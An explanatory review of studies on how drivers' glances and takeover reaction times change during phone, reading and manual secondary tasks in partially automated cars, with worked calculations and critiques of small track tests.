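# Driver glances and reaction times during secondary tasks in partially automated driving

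## What is partially automated driving, and how are glances and reactions measured?

In partially automated driving, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and takes over when needed. Ordinary cars on sale today offer this, usually by combining adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, with lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. Together, these systems relieve the driver of most steering and pedal work.

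Drivers do not always watch the road. They read messages, change the music and search for things in bags. Researchers call anything a driver does that is not part of driving a secondary task. To find out how much a secondary task interferes, they mostly measure glances (where the driver's eyes rest, and for how long) and reaction time (how long the driver needs to resume control). Two studies can use the same term for rather different quantities.

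### What the car does and what the driver does

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). Partial automation is Level 2. Under SAE's *J3016* (2018), a Level 2 system steers, controls speed, and switches off at once when the driver wants control. The driver has to detect and respond to other road users and obstacles, supervise the system, judge when to use it, and take back the whole task immediately whenever necessary. SAE replaced that edition in 2021 but kept the division of work. In a one-page chart, SAE (2021) tells drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features".

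At Level 3, conditional automation, the car performs the entire driving task under set conditions, including watching the road. One example is an automated lane keeping system, which performs the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026). The person in the driver's seat may do other things but must remain able to respond to a takeover request, the car's signal to resume control. The car must also allow time for the response, and under ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request.

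A takeover request is therefore a normal, planned event at Level 3. At Level 2 it is only one of several ways in which control comes back, and the driver cannot count on it:

- The driver sees a problem and steps in unprompted. SAE International's own example is a driver who notices in a curve that the cruise control is not keeping its distance, and brakes.
- The system drops out and shows a message at the same moment. The 2021 *Taxonomy* describes a steering feature (at Level 1, though the logic carries over) that loses a camera, displays a malfunction notice and disengages, so that the driver has to steer immediately.
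- The car checks whether the driver is supervising and gets no answer. Some Level 2 cars then brake to a full stop.
- The automation stops working properly without any warning, which is a silent failure.

SAE's levels describe the role that the design gives the driver, regardless of what the driver does. Someone who types on a phone while using a Level 2 feature is still the driver and is neglecting that role. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can move between levels during a trip.

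Much research on takeovers tests the Level 3 signal, a takeover request, in cars with Level 2 equipment. *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues, 2021) describes one such test on closed tracks in Austria. The 14 participants sat in a 2020 Toyota RAV4 running openpilot, an add-on system that steers and controls speed. Thirty seconds after the participant switched openpilot on, a separate mobile phone played a sound as the takeover request, although the car had detected nothing. This makes reaction times easier to measure because every participant has the same starting point, but it resembles only some of the ways a Level 2 driver regains control.

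Regulators are widening what Level 2 cars may do. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules, covers their approval under the name "driver control assistance systems". In January 2026, delegates endorsed an update that would let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere, including on city streets.

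### Kinds of secondary task, and why some clash with driving

A visual task, such as turning to check on a child in the back seat, needs mainly the eyes. A manual task, such as feeling around in a bag for keys, needs mainly the hands. Typing a text message is a visual-manual task because it needs both. A purely mental task, such as dwelling on an argument at work, needs neither.

Kircher (2007), in *Driver distraction*, a literature review for the Swedish road research institute VTI, found that some authors counted daydreaming, or being "lost in thought", as distraction, while others required an outside trigger. The categories of distraction also overlap. For their visual task, Morales-Alvarez and colleagues used the Stroop test, in which a phone displays the name of one colour in letters of another and the participant says the colour of the letters aloud. This "visual" task also required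 speech and kept a hand busy, because participants held the phone. The manual task, finding three screws in a bag of chocolate balls, overlapped less with the other categories. For the visual-manual task, participants typed a given text backwards on the phone.

The usual explanation for why some of these tasks interfere with driving more than others is multiple resource theory. Its author set it out in Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*. The idea is that people do not have one general pool of attention. They have several partly separate resources, and two tasks get in each other's way most when both are demanding and both need the same ones. Wickens separates the resources along four dimensions:

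- perceiving and thinking, as against choosing and carrying out an action;
- spatial material, as against words;
- seeing, as against hearing;
- within seeing, focal vision (the sharp central kind that reads text and recognises objects), as against ambient vision (the wide, coarse kind that senses movement and direction).

A simple version of the model turns this into a score. Each task gets 0 if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult, and the two scores are added. Then comes one point for each dimension on which the tasks compete, which makes 8 the worst possible total. Suppose a driver is supervising the car on an easy street (1) while typing a message (2). Both activities need perception, eyes and focal vision, so they clash on three dimensions, though one is mostly spatial and the other verbal. The total is 6. If the driver listens to an undemanding podcast instead, demand falls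 to 2 and the only clash left is that both activities need perception, for a total of 3. (These scores are an invented illustration, and another scorer might quibble with them.)

Wickens reports a test of the model in a driving simulator, with three kinds of road and three ways of presenting tasks: by sound, on a head-up display or on a lower display. Across the nine combinations, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the response to unexpected hazards suffered, but with so few combinations the figure looks more precise than it is. The model predicted lane keeping poorly. Wickens says this is because drivers can hold a lane with ambient vision while they glance down, and because they protected lane keeping at the expense of other things.

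This is awkward for partial automation because the car takes over lane keeping, which drivers can partly manage with their eyes elsewhere, and leaves them to spot hazards, which needs the same focal vision as a phone screen. The theory also gives reason to expect that drivers will look away from the road less when reaching into a bag than when using a phone, but take longer to get the hand back to the wheel. Wickens built the model to rank combinations of tasks, so it can't be used to determine how much interference is acceptable.

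### Glances and the look-up cycle

A glance is an unbroken period of looking at one area, such as the road or a phone. The international standard for measuring glances is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2026. During a glance, the eyes usually make several stops, called fixations, which typically last 0.1 to 2 seconds each, and jump between them. ISO counts this as one glance as long as the eyes stay within the area. A glance is timed from when the eyes begin to move towards the area until they move away, so it includes the time spent getting there.

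A driver with a secondary task tends to alternate. The eyes go down to the phone, up to the road, down again. One full cycle is one task glance plus one road glance, and most of the common measures come from it:

- mean task glance: the average length of one look at the task;
- mean road glance: the average length of one look at the road;
- look-up rate: how many times per second the eyes move from the task to the road, in hertz (Hz);
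- share of time on the road: the percentage of the whole period that the driver spends looking at the road;
- long glance: a single look away from the road lasting more than two seconds, a limit that comes from crash studies.

If each cycle lasts as long as one average task glance plus one average road glance, the number of cycles per second is one divided by that length:

look-up rate ≈ 1 / (mean task glance + mean road glance)

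share of time on the road ≈ mean road glance / (mean task glance + mean road glance)

Three invented drivers show why neither number is enough alone.

| Driver | Mean task glance | Mean road glance | Look-up rate | Share of time on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.5 s | 1.0 s | 0.40 Hz | 40% |
| Ben | 3.0 s | 2.0 s | 0.20 Hz | 40% |
| Carla | 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.50 Hz | 25% |

Anna and Ben watch the road for the same share of the time, but Ben looks away for three seconds at a time, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres. Carla looks up more often than either of them but sees the least of the road, because her road glances are so short. Looking up often helps only if each glance is long enough for the driver to take something in. Kircher's review found a similar effect in manual driving, where repeated glances away harmed driving more than a single glance of the same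 length, apparently because drivers looked away again before they had fully caught up with the traffic.

Real data fit the formula fairly well. When participants in the Austrian test typed backwards at 50 km/h, their mean task glance was 3.54 seconds and their mean road glance 0.95 seconds. The formula gives 0.22 Hz for these values, and Morales-Alvarez and colleagues measured 0.23 Hz. The fit is worse for the Stroop test at 30 km/h, where the formula gives 0.19 Hz and the measured rate was 0.245 Hz. Some mismatch is inevitable, because an average of each driver's own rate is higher than the rate for an average cycle, and a trial of about half a minute cuts off cycles at both ends. The formula also assumes that drivers look only at the task or the road. Glances at mirrors or the speedometer lengthen the cycle, and studies have to decide how to classify them. ISO does not count the rear-view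 mirror as part of the road ahead, so a mirror check is recorded as time off the road.

A worse problem with averages is that they hide rare, very long glances. A driver who looks at a screen nineteen times for one second and once for six seconds has a mean task glance of 1.25 seconds, but a car at 50 km/h travels more than 80 metres during the six-second glance. In *Does order matter?* (Lee, Roberts and colleagues, 2017), 80 people tuned a radio while driving a car without partial automation on real highways. The mean glance at the controls lasted 1.02 seconds, but 5% of the glances lasted more than two seconds.

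The two measures can also change by very different amounts. In *Multitasking while Driving* (Ebel, Lingenfelder and Vogelsang, 2023), the mean glance at the car's touchscreen was 36% longer under partial automation than in manual driving, while the odds of a glance over two seconds were 3.6 times as high. Reporting only the mean would have made that change look modest. ISO's list of measures includes the longest glance partly for this reason, though a single maximum depends heavily on the length of the recording.

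### Eye-tracking glasses, hand-coded video and cabin cameras

The track test used eye-tracking glasses, which record the wearer's view and mark the point the eyes are aimed at. The glasses move with the head, so they keep working when the driver bends over a bag. Each participant had to calibrate them first. The researchers then marked by hand which video frames showed the driver looking at the road and which showed the driver looking at the task. This was manageable with 14 people and short trials, but would be impractical with thousands of trips. Wearing the glasses also reminds participants that somebody is studying where they look.

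Lee and colleagues filmed the driver's face instead, at 15 frames per second. Two people independently coded every glance from the video, and a third stepped in when they disagreed about the target, the number of glances or the start and end, or when their timings differed by more than 200 milliseconds (three frames). Drivers don't have to wear any equipment, and anyone with the video can check the coding. But coders have to infer the target from the driver's head and eyes, which works for telling the road from the centre console and less well for telling apart two displays side by side. Differences in glance length of about a tenth of a second are also close to the limit of what such video can resolve.

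Ebel and colleagues tracked drivers' eyes with a stereo camera that was already installed behind the steering wheel of Mercedes-Benz test cars. The system assigned each look to an area such as the road or the touchscreen. More than 100 cars sent in data over a year, far more than people could have coded by hand. The system recognised more than 90% of looks at the touchscreen, but it saved no video, so nobody can check the looks it missed or see what a driver was trying to do.

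Researchers also filter out much of the data in large datasets of this kind. Ebel and colleagues began with 98,038 sequences of touchscreen use and kept 31,378. They excluded nearly half of the original set because the front passenger's seat belt was fastened and a passenger might have been touching the screen, so the findings describe people driving alone. They excluded another 7,259 because the driver never looked from the screen to the road or back during the sequence. Many of these were probably a couple of quick taps within one glance, but some may have been long stares, which are especially relevant to safety.

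Raw eye data also need cleaning, because a camera loses the eyes whenever the driver blinks. ISO's definitions supply most of the thresholds:

- A closure of up to 300 milliseconds is a normal blink. From 500 milliseconds it counts as an eyelid closure that may point to a microsleep.
- A "look" of 120 milliseconds or less is not a glance. The eyes were only passing over the area on their way somewhere else, as when they sweep across a head-up display on the way down to the instruments. ISO calls this a fly-through.

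To apply these definitions, Ebel and colleagues ignored eyelid closures shorter than 500 milliseconds if the driver was looking at the same area before and after. They filled tracking gaps of up to 300 milliseconds if the area was the same before and after the gap, and up to 120 milliseconds if it was different. They also merged fly-throughs into the neighbouring glances.

This filtering changes the results. Without the blink rule, a three-second glance at a phone with a blink in the middle is counted as two glances of about a second and a half each. That lowers the mean glance duration, raises the number of glances and removes a long glance from the data. If a study does not report its filtering, its count of long glances is hard to compare with counts from other studies.

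### The steps of a takeover

Reaction time is measured from a takeover request to the driver's first measurable control action. The driver has several things to do during this interval and after it.

| Step | What happens | Where a study could stop the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The driver hears the signal | No visible sign to record |
| Look up | The eyes leave the task | The eyes reach the road |
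| Free the hands | The driver puts down the phone or lets go of the bag | The hand is empty |
| Touch | A hand reaches the wheel or a foot the pedal | A sensor registers contact, or the system switches off |
| Decide | The driver works out what the traffic requires | No visible sign to record |
| Manoeuvre | The driver steers or brakes | Steering or braking passes a set threshold, or the car is safely past the hazard |

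Drivers do not always look up before reaching for the wheel. They can reach for it while still raising their eyes, and some grab it first and look afterwards. Secondary tasks can also delay different steps. For example, using a screen delays looking up, while handling a bag delays reaching for the wheel.

If a driver looks at the road 0.6 seconds after a tone, touches the wheel after 1.4 seconds and brakes firmly after 2.5, any of these times could be reported as the driver's reaction time. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues measured until openpilot disengaged, which happened as soon as the participant put hands on the wheel or pressed a pedal. In the earlier work they cite, takeover times range from under one second in a real car to about seven seconds in a simulator. Different end points are one of several reasons for this range.

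Stopping the clock at first touch is exact, since the car's data show the moment of disengagement, but it leaves out the last two steps in the table. Those steps hardly existed in the Austrian test because the road was straight, there was no other traffic, and nothing outside the car had prompted the signal, so participants had nothing to work out or avoid. Their times show how fast people can get a hand or foot to the controls. Takeover quality, meaning how safely the driver controls the car afterwards, needs other measurements, such as how hard the driver brakes, how well the car holds its lane or how close it comes to a collision.

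A silent failure also makes it harder to decide when to start timing the driver's reaction, because there is no signal to count from. Researchers have to start either when the automation fails or when the driver could first have seen that something was wrong, and those moments can be seconds apart.

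## How often and for how long do drivers look up from each kind of task?

Drivers in the Austrian track test looked up every three to five seconds while using a phone, and their looks at the road averaged about a second or less. When they felt around in a bag, they mostly kept watching the road. In an earlier German test, which Morales-Alvarez also led, drivers using a phone looked at the road even less often, and each look was shorter. Both tests were small, and some of their numbers are inconsistent.

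### Three tasks on a straight, empty track

The Austrian track was straight, empty and 645 metres long. In each run, the participant spent the 30 seconds before the takeover request naming the colours of words on a phone, typing a text backwards on the phone, or finding screws in a bag.

The track was too short for long runs. In 30 seconds a car covers 250 metres at 30 km/h and 417 metres at 50 km/h, and the driver also needs space to speed up and stop. The results therefore describe the first 30 seconds of an assigned task. They can't show whether drivers look up less after ten uneventful minutes.

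| Task | Speed | Look-up rate | Look-ups in 30 s | Mean road glance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual (naming colours) | 30 km/h | 0.25 Hz | about 7 | 0.85 s |
| Visual (naming colours) | 50 km/h | 0.34 Hz | about 10 | 1.10 s |
| Visual-manual (typing backwards) | 30 km/h | 0.19 Hz | about 6 | 0.66 s |
| Visual-manual (typing backwards) | 50 km/h | 0.23 Hz | about 7 | 0.95 s |
| Manual (finding screws) | both | about 0.05 Hz | 1 or 2 | about 12 s |

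At both speeds, drivers looked up at the road more often and for slightly longer during the colour-word task than while typing, possibly because each colour word is short and followed by a natural stopping point. Someone typing a text backwards has to remember their place and find it again after every look away, so interrupting the task takes more effort.

The manual task has by far the lowest look-up rate. A driver who watches the road for the whole 30 seconds has a look-up rate of zero, but so does one who stares into the bag the whole time. The mean road glance of about 12 seconds (last column) shows that most participants were closer to the first case and found the screws largely by touch.

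The 12-second figure is rough because the 14 drivers looked up only once or twice per run, or about 20 times in total at each speed. The 30-second runs were also too short to measure such long glances properly. If a driver watched the road for a whole run, the data show only that the glance lasted at least 30 seconds.

### How much of the time the drivers watched the road

For typing at 50 km/h, the mean road glance divided by the length of a full cycle gives this share of time on the road:

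0.95 / (3.54 + 0.95) ≈ 21%

The same calculation gives 12% for typing at 30 km/h, and 16% at 30 km/h and 35% at 50 km/h for naming colours. Of these four conditions, drivers looked up most when naming colours at 50 km/h, and even then they spent about two-thirds of the time looking at a phone while supposed to be supervising the car.

Multiplying how often drivers look up by how long each look lasts also gives the share of time they watch the road. If they look up 0.23 times per second for 0.95 seconds each time, they watch the road for 0.23 × 0.95 ≈ 22% of the time. The two methods should give the same share, and they mostly do.

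| Task and speed | Rate calculated from mean glances | Reported rate | Share from mean glances | Share from reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, 30 km/h | 0.19 Hz | 0.25 Hz | 16% | 21% |
| Visual, 50 km/h | 0.32 Hz | 0.34 Hz | 35% | 37% |
| Visual-manual, 30 km/h | 0.18 Hz | 0.19 Hz | 12% | 13% |
| Visual-manual, 50 km/h | 0.22 Hz | 0.23 Hz | 21% | 22% |

The calculated rate is lower than the reported one in every row, mainly because the drivers looked up at different rates. Suppose one driver completes a cycle every 2 seconds and another every 8 seconds. Their look-up rates of 0.5 and 0.125 Hz average 0.31 Hz, but their average cycle of 5 seconds gives a rate of only 0.2 Hz. This gap widens as the drivers differ more. The large gap for naming colours at 30 km/h suggests that some participants looked up far more often than others, so the true share in that condition could be between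 about 16% and 21%.

For the manual task, the second method gives 0.05 × 12 ≈ 60%. This is probably too low because it leaves out the time drivers spent watching the road before they first looked into the bag. With so few looks per run, that time could be a large part of the total.

The average look at the phone in these runs also met or exceeded the two-second limit for a long glance. At 30 km/h, it lasted about 4.4 seconds when drivers were naming colours and 4.8 seconds when they were typing. At 50 km/h, it lasted about 2 seconds for naming colours and 3.5 seconds for typing, and the car travelled 49 metres during a typical look while typing.

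According to the paper's discussion, the visual task held drivers' gaze for longer than the visual-manual task, but these figures, from the paper's own table, show longer task glances for the visual-manual task at both speeds. The differences in task-glance length were not statistically significant, so neither ranking has much support. For the manual task, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. Since a glance can't last less than zero seconds, this usually means that most values were short and a few were very long, in which case the mean describes hardly any of the drivers.

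### Reading and writing on a phone at 60 km/h

*Vehicle Automation Field Test* (Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues, 2020) describes the German test. Fifteen people took part, but the researchers excluded two whose recordings were too noisy. The remaining 13 had an average age of 28. Each accelerated to 60 km/h on a closed, slightly curved two-lane road without traffic, switched on a lane keeping system and let go of the wheel. The takeover request came 20 seconds later.

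Every participant drove once with no task, once while reading a text aloud from a smartphone and once while writing a given text on it. Both texts were German tongue twisters. To make writing more demanding, the researchers gave the phone an English keyboard layout, which swaps the Y and Z keys compared with the German one. A camera in the car filmed the participant, and an observer reviewed the images and pressed a key to mark when the eyes moved.

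Morales-Alvarez and colleagues describe automated steering but do not say whether the car also controlled its speed. If the drivers still had to use the accelerator, the system was Level 1 driver assistance, and the results apply to partial automation only by analogy.

| Condition | Looks at the road per driver | Mean length of a look | Looks by all 13 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task | 4.77 | 0.61 s | 62 |
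| Reading | 2.23 | 0.64 s | 29 |
| Writing | 1.46 | 0.46 s | 19 |

The last column, which is the average multiplied by 13, shows how little data there is. All the test's findings on glances during writing come from 19 looks at the road.

The paper gives counts but no rates. If the counts cover the 20 seconds before the request, drivers looked up at a rate of about 0.11 Hz while reading and 0.07 Hz while writing. Multiplying the number of looks by their length gives about 1.4 seconds of looking at the road for reading and 0.7 seconds for writing, or 7% and 3% of the time. These shares are well below the Austrian ones. The tasks and cars differed, and a car camera may miss quick looks that eye-tracking glasses catch, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the drivers.

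The figures for driving without a task don't make sense as reported. The same multiplication gives 2.9 seconds of watching the road, or about 15% of the 20 seconds, yet the paper states that drivers without a task kept their eyes on the road. It also defines a look at the road as moving the eyes away from the phone screen, but these drivers had no phone task to look up from. Perhaps the observer recorded looks *away* from the road in this condition. This is a guess, but it would mean that drivers watched the road about 85% of the time, which is believable.

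The paper's comparison between having a task and having none is not usable for glances, because a driver who watches the road without interruption has no looks to count. The count fell from 4.77 to 2.23 when drivers started reading, a highly significant difference, but that could mean they paid more attention to the road or less.

The comparison between reading and writing is more reliable, since both involve looking up from the same phone. Drivers looked up less often (p = 0.035) and for less time (p = 0.017) when writing than when reading. The paper reports nine comparisons of this kind, including those for reaction time, and neither result would pass a strict correction for nine tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.006. The difference is more credible because the Austrian test, which used other tasks and better eye tracking, also found fewer and shorter looks at the road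 when the task also required typing.

In the study by Morales-Alvarez and colleagues, 11 of 13 participants said they trusted the automation when they had no task, 6 when they were reading and only 3 when they were writing. Yet they looked at the road least when they were writing. The researchers interpret the small number of looks as a sign of trust, but they also remark that phones make people forget they are on the road. That explanation fits both the looks and the reported trust much better.

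### Why drivers look up when they do

A driver looking at a phone gradually loses track of what the car is doing. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) uses this idea in a computer model of a driver who has to search a display while driving.

While the simulated driver looks at the display, it can only estimate the car's position from what it last saw. Every tenth of a second adds some error to the estimate. If the uncertainty at the start is σ₀ and each step adds errors of size σₚ (from steering and the like) and σₜ (from misjudging time), then after n steps without looking at the road the uncertainty is:

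σₙ = √(σ₀² + n(σₚ² + σₜ²))

In the model's training, high uncertainty tended to lead to a penalty for leaving the road. As a glance away from the road goes on, this risk lowers the expected value of continuing it, while getting closer to finishing the search raises that value. The eyes return to the road when looking there has the higher expected value. Moving them takes 0.2 seconds in each direction, and the driver needs several moments of looking before the estimate is accurate again, so a very short look at the road removes only part of the uncertainty.

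Jokinen and colleagues compared the model with people who searched for items on a display in a driving simulator. Across eight conditions, it accounted for 89% of the variation in the average length of glances at the display. They had adjusted the model's noise settings to these same data, which made a good fit more likely. With the same settings, the model also reproduced the main pattern in data from real Mercedes-Benz cars, but the glance lengths it predicted were somewhat off.

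The model helps explain why tasks on the track differed. Drivers searching a bag by touch keep their eyes on the road, so their uncertainty never builds up. It does build up when they type, but slowly, because the road is empty and straight and the car steers itself, so they can look down for several seconds before they feel uneasy. The model also predicts longer glances for more complex tasks on the display.

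But the simulated driver has only to stay on the road and keep to the right speed, both of which a partially automated car already handles. The simulation doesn't include hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out or another car braking. A driver who looks up only when unsure of the car's lane position may do so far too rarely to notice them.

The model predicts shorter looks at the display in curves, because uncertainty about the car's position grows faster there. In the German test, drivers looked up from the phone more often as they approached the curve, whichever task they were doing. The paper shows this in a chart but reports no significance test for it.

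Data from ordinary roads are consistent with this. Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, analysed 10,139 sequences of touchscreen use from the Mercedes-Benz test fleet. The odds that a driver used the map during a sequence were about a third lower on curves than on straight roads. In manual driving at up to 50 km/h, the odds of a glance at the screen longer than two seconds were also about a third lower on curves. The researchers identified curves from steering-wheel angle, so at low speeds some were probably turns at junctions, where drivers have other reasons to look up.

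All this suggests that the straight Austrian track produced fewer look-ups than a winding road would have done with the same tasks.

### One task cannot stand for a whole category

In the Austrian test, drivers looked up less from typing backwards than from naming colours. This may be because typing uses the hands as well as the eyes, or because typing backwards is hard, since the driver has to hold a text in memory, reverse it and hit small keys. The test had only one task of each kind, so the results fit either explanation.

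To separate the two, researchers would need at least an easy and a hard version of each kind of task. If drivers looked up as often while copying a four-digit number as while naming colours, then using their hands would not be what keeps them from looking up. A hard visual task, such as following a dense legal text, might produce fewer look-ups than an easy typing task.

*Effects of Distraction in On-Road Level 2 Automated Driving* (2021) describes a larger test, in which 36 people drove a Tesla Model S on a test track, both manually and with Autopilot, while doing secondary tasks. Unlike the Austrian test, it deliberately varied how distracting the tasks were. According to Ebel and colleagues' summary, drivers looked away from the road for longer when the task was highly distracting.

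The categories are also too broad. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, argue that one main feature is not enough to classify everyday activities. They point out that watching a film and watching the scenery are both visual tasks, but only somebody watching the scenery might notice what the traffic is doing. Their argument concerns Level 3, where drivers are allowed to look away, but it applies at least as much to glances at Level 2, where a "visual" task on a phone in the driver's lap makes very different demands from one on a display near the windscreen.

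The German comparison of reading and writing is somewhat cleaner than the Austrian one, because the phone and the type of text stayed the same. But the two tasks still differed in more than the use of the hands, since the researchers had deliberately made writing harder with the unfamiliar keyboard.

Later work by the same group has not settled this. For *Automated Vehicle Driver Monitoring Dataset from Real-World Scenarios* (2024), Sabry, Morales-Alvarez and Olaverri-Monreal filmed 17 people in a car that drove itself around a university campus. The participants read a book, a magazine or a newspaper, used a phone, made a call, drank from a bottle or just sat still. These tasks were more varied than those in the earlier tests, which included only one reading task. But the videos were meant for training software to recognise activities, so Sabry and colleagues labelled what each person was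 doing and not where they were looking. One picture shows a driver who keeps checking the surroundings while reading a newspaper, but nobody has reported how often that happened. The 200 minutes of video are openly available, so other researchers could try to code the glances, though short ones would be hard to see because the resolution is low and the camera was on the passenger side.

### When nobody tells the driver what to do

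In both track tests, the researchers told participants to do the tasks, which causes a distortion that Ebel and colleagues call an "instruction effect". Drivers on a real road can wait for a quiet moment, stop halfway or decide that a message isn't urgent, but they have little reason to do so on a closed track with no traffic and a researcher waiting for results.

Using a statistical model, Ebel and colleagues estimated that drivers using the touchscreen in Mercedes-Benz cars typically looked at it for about 1.6 seconds at a time under partial automation on straight roads at up to 50 km/h. The Austrian averages for the two phone tasks were between 2 and 4.8 seconds. Part of the gap arises because the model uses the logarithm of glance length, which gives very long glances less weight than an ordinary mean does. A screen fixed to the dashboard is also easier to use in short looks than a handheld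 phone, and the Mercedes-Benz drivers were company employees who knew the cars well. Still, it would be a mistake to treat four-second looks at a phone on a test track as typical of everyday driving.

Drivers on public roads can also look away for a very long time when they have no duty to supervise the car. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* covers drives in which the car was fully responsible for the driving. In the 30 seconds before a takeover request, the typical driver looked at the road 41% of the time, compared with 75% in manual driving. Some looks away from the road lasted more than 20 seconds, and the longest lasted about five minutes. The 41% is still higher than any of the shares for phone tasks in the Austrian test, where drivers were supposed to be supervising. This is probably because drivers on the public road were free to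 do nothing, while participants on the track had a task that filled the whole 30 seconds.

The length of each look at the road matters as well as the total. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026) measured glances during several in-car tasks, including hands-free phone calls and spoken conversations with Google's Gemini Live assistant. In both of these tasks, drivers' looks at the road averaged more than six seconds, which earlier studies had found was long enough to rebuild awareness of the traffic. In the Austrian test, drivers looked at the road for that long only when the task was searching for screws. During that test's phone tasks, they looked down again after 1.1 seconds or less. That may be long enough to see that a track is still empty, but most people can't take in a city street with cyclists, parked cars and a crossing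 ahead within a second.

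## How much does each kind of task slow the reaction to a takeover request?

On the two test tracks, drivers with no secondary task took about 0.8 seconds to put a hand on the wheel or a foot on a pedal after the takeover request. Reading or naming colours on a phone added 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Typing on a phone or searching a bag added 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. Simulator studies often report total times of two to three seconds, largely because they time a later action in a more difficult situation.

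### Reaction times in the two track tests

In the Austrian test, timing stopped when the driver touched the wheel or pressed a pedal. The last two columns give the difference from driving with no task.

| Task | 30 km/h | 50 km/h | Added at 30 km/h | Added at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | 0.76 s | | |
| Visual (naming colours) | 1.23 s | 1.13 s | 0.41 s | 0.37 s |
| Manual (finding screws) | 1.41 s | 1.38 s | 0.59 s | 0.62 s |
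| Visual-manual (typing backwards) | 1.60 s | 1.35 s | 0.77 s | 0.59 s |

A car at 50 km/h travels about eight metres in the extra 0.6 seconds that searching or typing cost.

At both speeds, drivers reacted significantly faster with no task than with any of the three tasks (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and significantly faster when naming colours than when typing. The difference between naming colours and searching the bag was significant only at 50 km/h. Reaction times when searching the bag and when typing did not differ significantly at either speed.

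The choice of statistical test may explain why the difference at 30 km/h was not significant. At that speed, drivers reacted 0.17 seconds more slowly when searching than when naming colours, and Morales-Alvarez and colleagues report a p-value of 0.35 for this difference. Treating the four conditions as separate groups of people reproduces that value from the published means and standard deviations. But the same 14 people did all four, and a test that compares each driver's runs with one another can usually detect smaller differences.

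The paper's table of comparisons also contains errors at 50 km/h. It lists a difference of 3.706 seconds between no task and naming colours, but the means differ by 0.37 seconds (presumably a misplaced decimal point). It lists a difference of 0.37 seconds between no task and searching, but the means differ by 0.62 seconds. The means agree with the paper's text, so they are safer to use.

Reaction times varied most for typing at 30 km/h, with a standard deviation of 0.33 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would have needed about 2.2 seconds to react. The test included 14 people, too few to show how common such slow reactions are.

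The German test, run at 60 km/h, measured how long drivers took to get their hands on the wheel. They took 0.74 seconds with no task, 1.03 seconds when reading from the phone and 1.21 seconds when writing on it. All three pairwise differences were significant (p ≤ 0.005), though only just after a strict correction for the paper's nine comparisons.

Morales-Alvarez and colleagues also checked whether drivers familiar with lane keeping systems reacted differently, and found no correlation above 0.13. But with 13 drivers, the study would have detected only a very strong link.

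### Why searching a bag was so slow

Drivers searching the bag were already mostly watching the road, but they took about 1.4 seconds to react, nearly twice as long as drivers with no task. If looking up caused most of the delay, searching should have led to the fastest reactions of the three tasks.

The likely explanation is that timing stopped when the driver touched the steering wheel, which requires a free hand but not looking. After the sound, someone searching a bag has to let go of the screws, pull the hand out from among the chocolate balls and move it to the wheel. Someone naming colours aloud can hold the phone in one hand and reach for the wheel with the other. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues likewise suggest that drivers could take the wheel quickly in the colour task, despite its mental difficulty, because it was visual.

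Drivers could also have switched openpilot off by pressing a pedal, and a bag doesn't get in the way of the feet. If they had relied on the pedals, searching the bag would have delayed them little, so most of them probably reached for the wheel.

The times also hint at how the delays combine. Suppose that naming colours shows the cost of looking up, and searching shows the cost of freeing a hand. If drivers did these things one after the other, their reaction time when typing at 30 km/h should be:

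0.82 + 0.41 + 0.59 = 1.82 s

If they did both at once, only the longer delay would count:

0.82 + 0.59 = 1.41 s

The measured time was 1.60 seconds, about halfway between the two estimates. At 50 km/h, the same calculations give 1.75 and 1.38 seconds, and the measured time was 1.35 seconds. Drivers therefore seem to have raised their eyes and freed their hands at least partly at the same time. This is a rough check, because drivers naming colours also held a phone in one hand, and typing backwards was harder than either of the other tasks.

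Wandtner (2018), in *Non-driving related tasks in highly automated driving*, tested the effect of holding something more directly. Thirty people in a driving simulator travelled along a motorway at 120 km/h under Level 3 automation while working on short sentences of five or six words. There were four versions of the task:

- hearing each sentence and repeating it;
- reading it aloud from a tablet fixed to the centre console;
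- copying it by typing on the fixed tablet;
- copying it by typing on a tablet held in the hands.

Every driver did all four versions of the task, plus a run with no task. All versions used the same kind of sentences, so differences between them should come mainly from how drivers took in the words and how they responded.

A sensor in the steering wheel recorded when drivers first touched it after the takeover request. They took significantly longer to touch the wheel after typing on the handheld tablet than in any other condition. Typing on the fixed tablet did not delay them significantly compared with no task. Drivers rated the two typing tasks as about equally demanding (7.1 for handheld and 7.3 for fixed on a 15-point scale), so the extra delay probably came from having to handle the tablet. Five drivers put it on the passenger seat before taking over, 12 dropped it onto their thighs,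 and 13 kept hold of it and took the wheel with the other hand.

Reluctance to stop typing doesn't explain the delay either. For 15 drivers, half of the total, the task stayed available after the request, so they could choose whether to continue. Eleven of them stopped the handheld typing at once, while only four stopped repeating sentences aloud.

Wandtner found that reading aloud from the fixed tablet significantly delayed the first touch compared with no task, even though it left both hands free. Typing on the same tablet caused no significant delay. Perhaps a hand already raised to type was closer to the wheel than one resting in the driver's lap.

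### When touching the wheel is not enough

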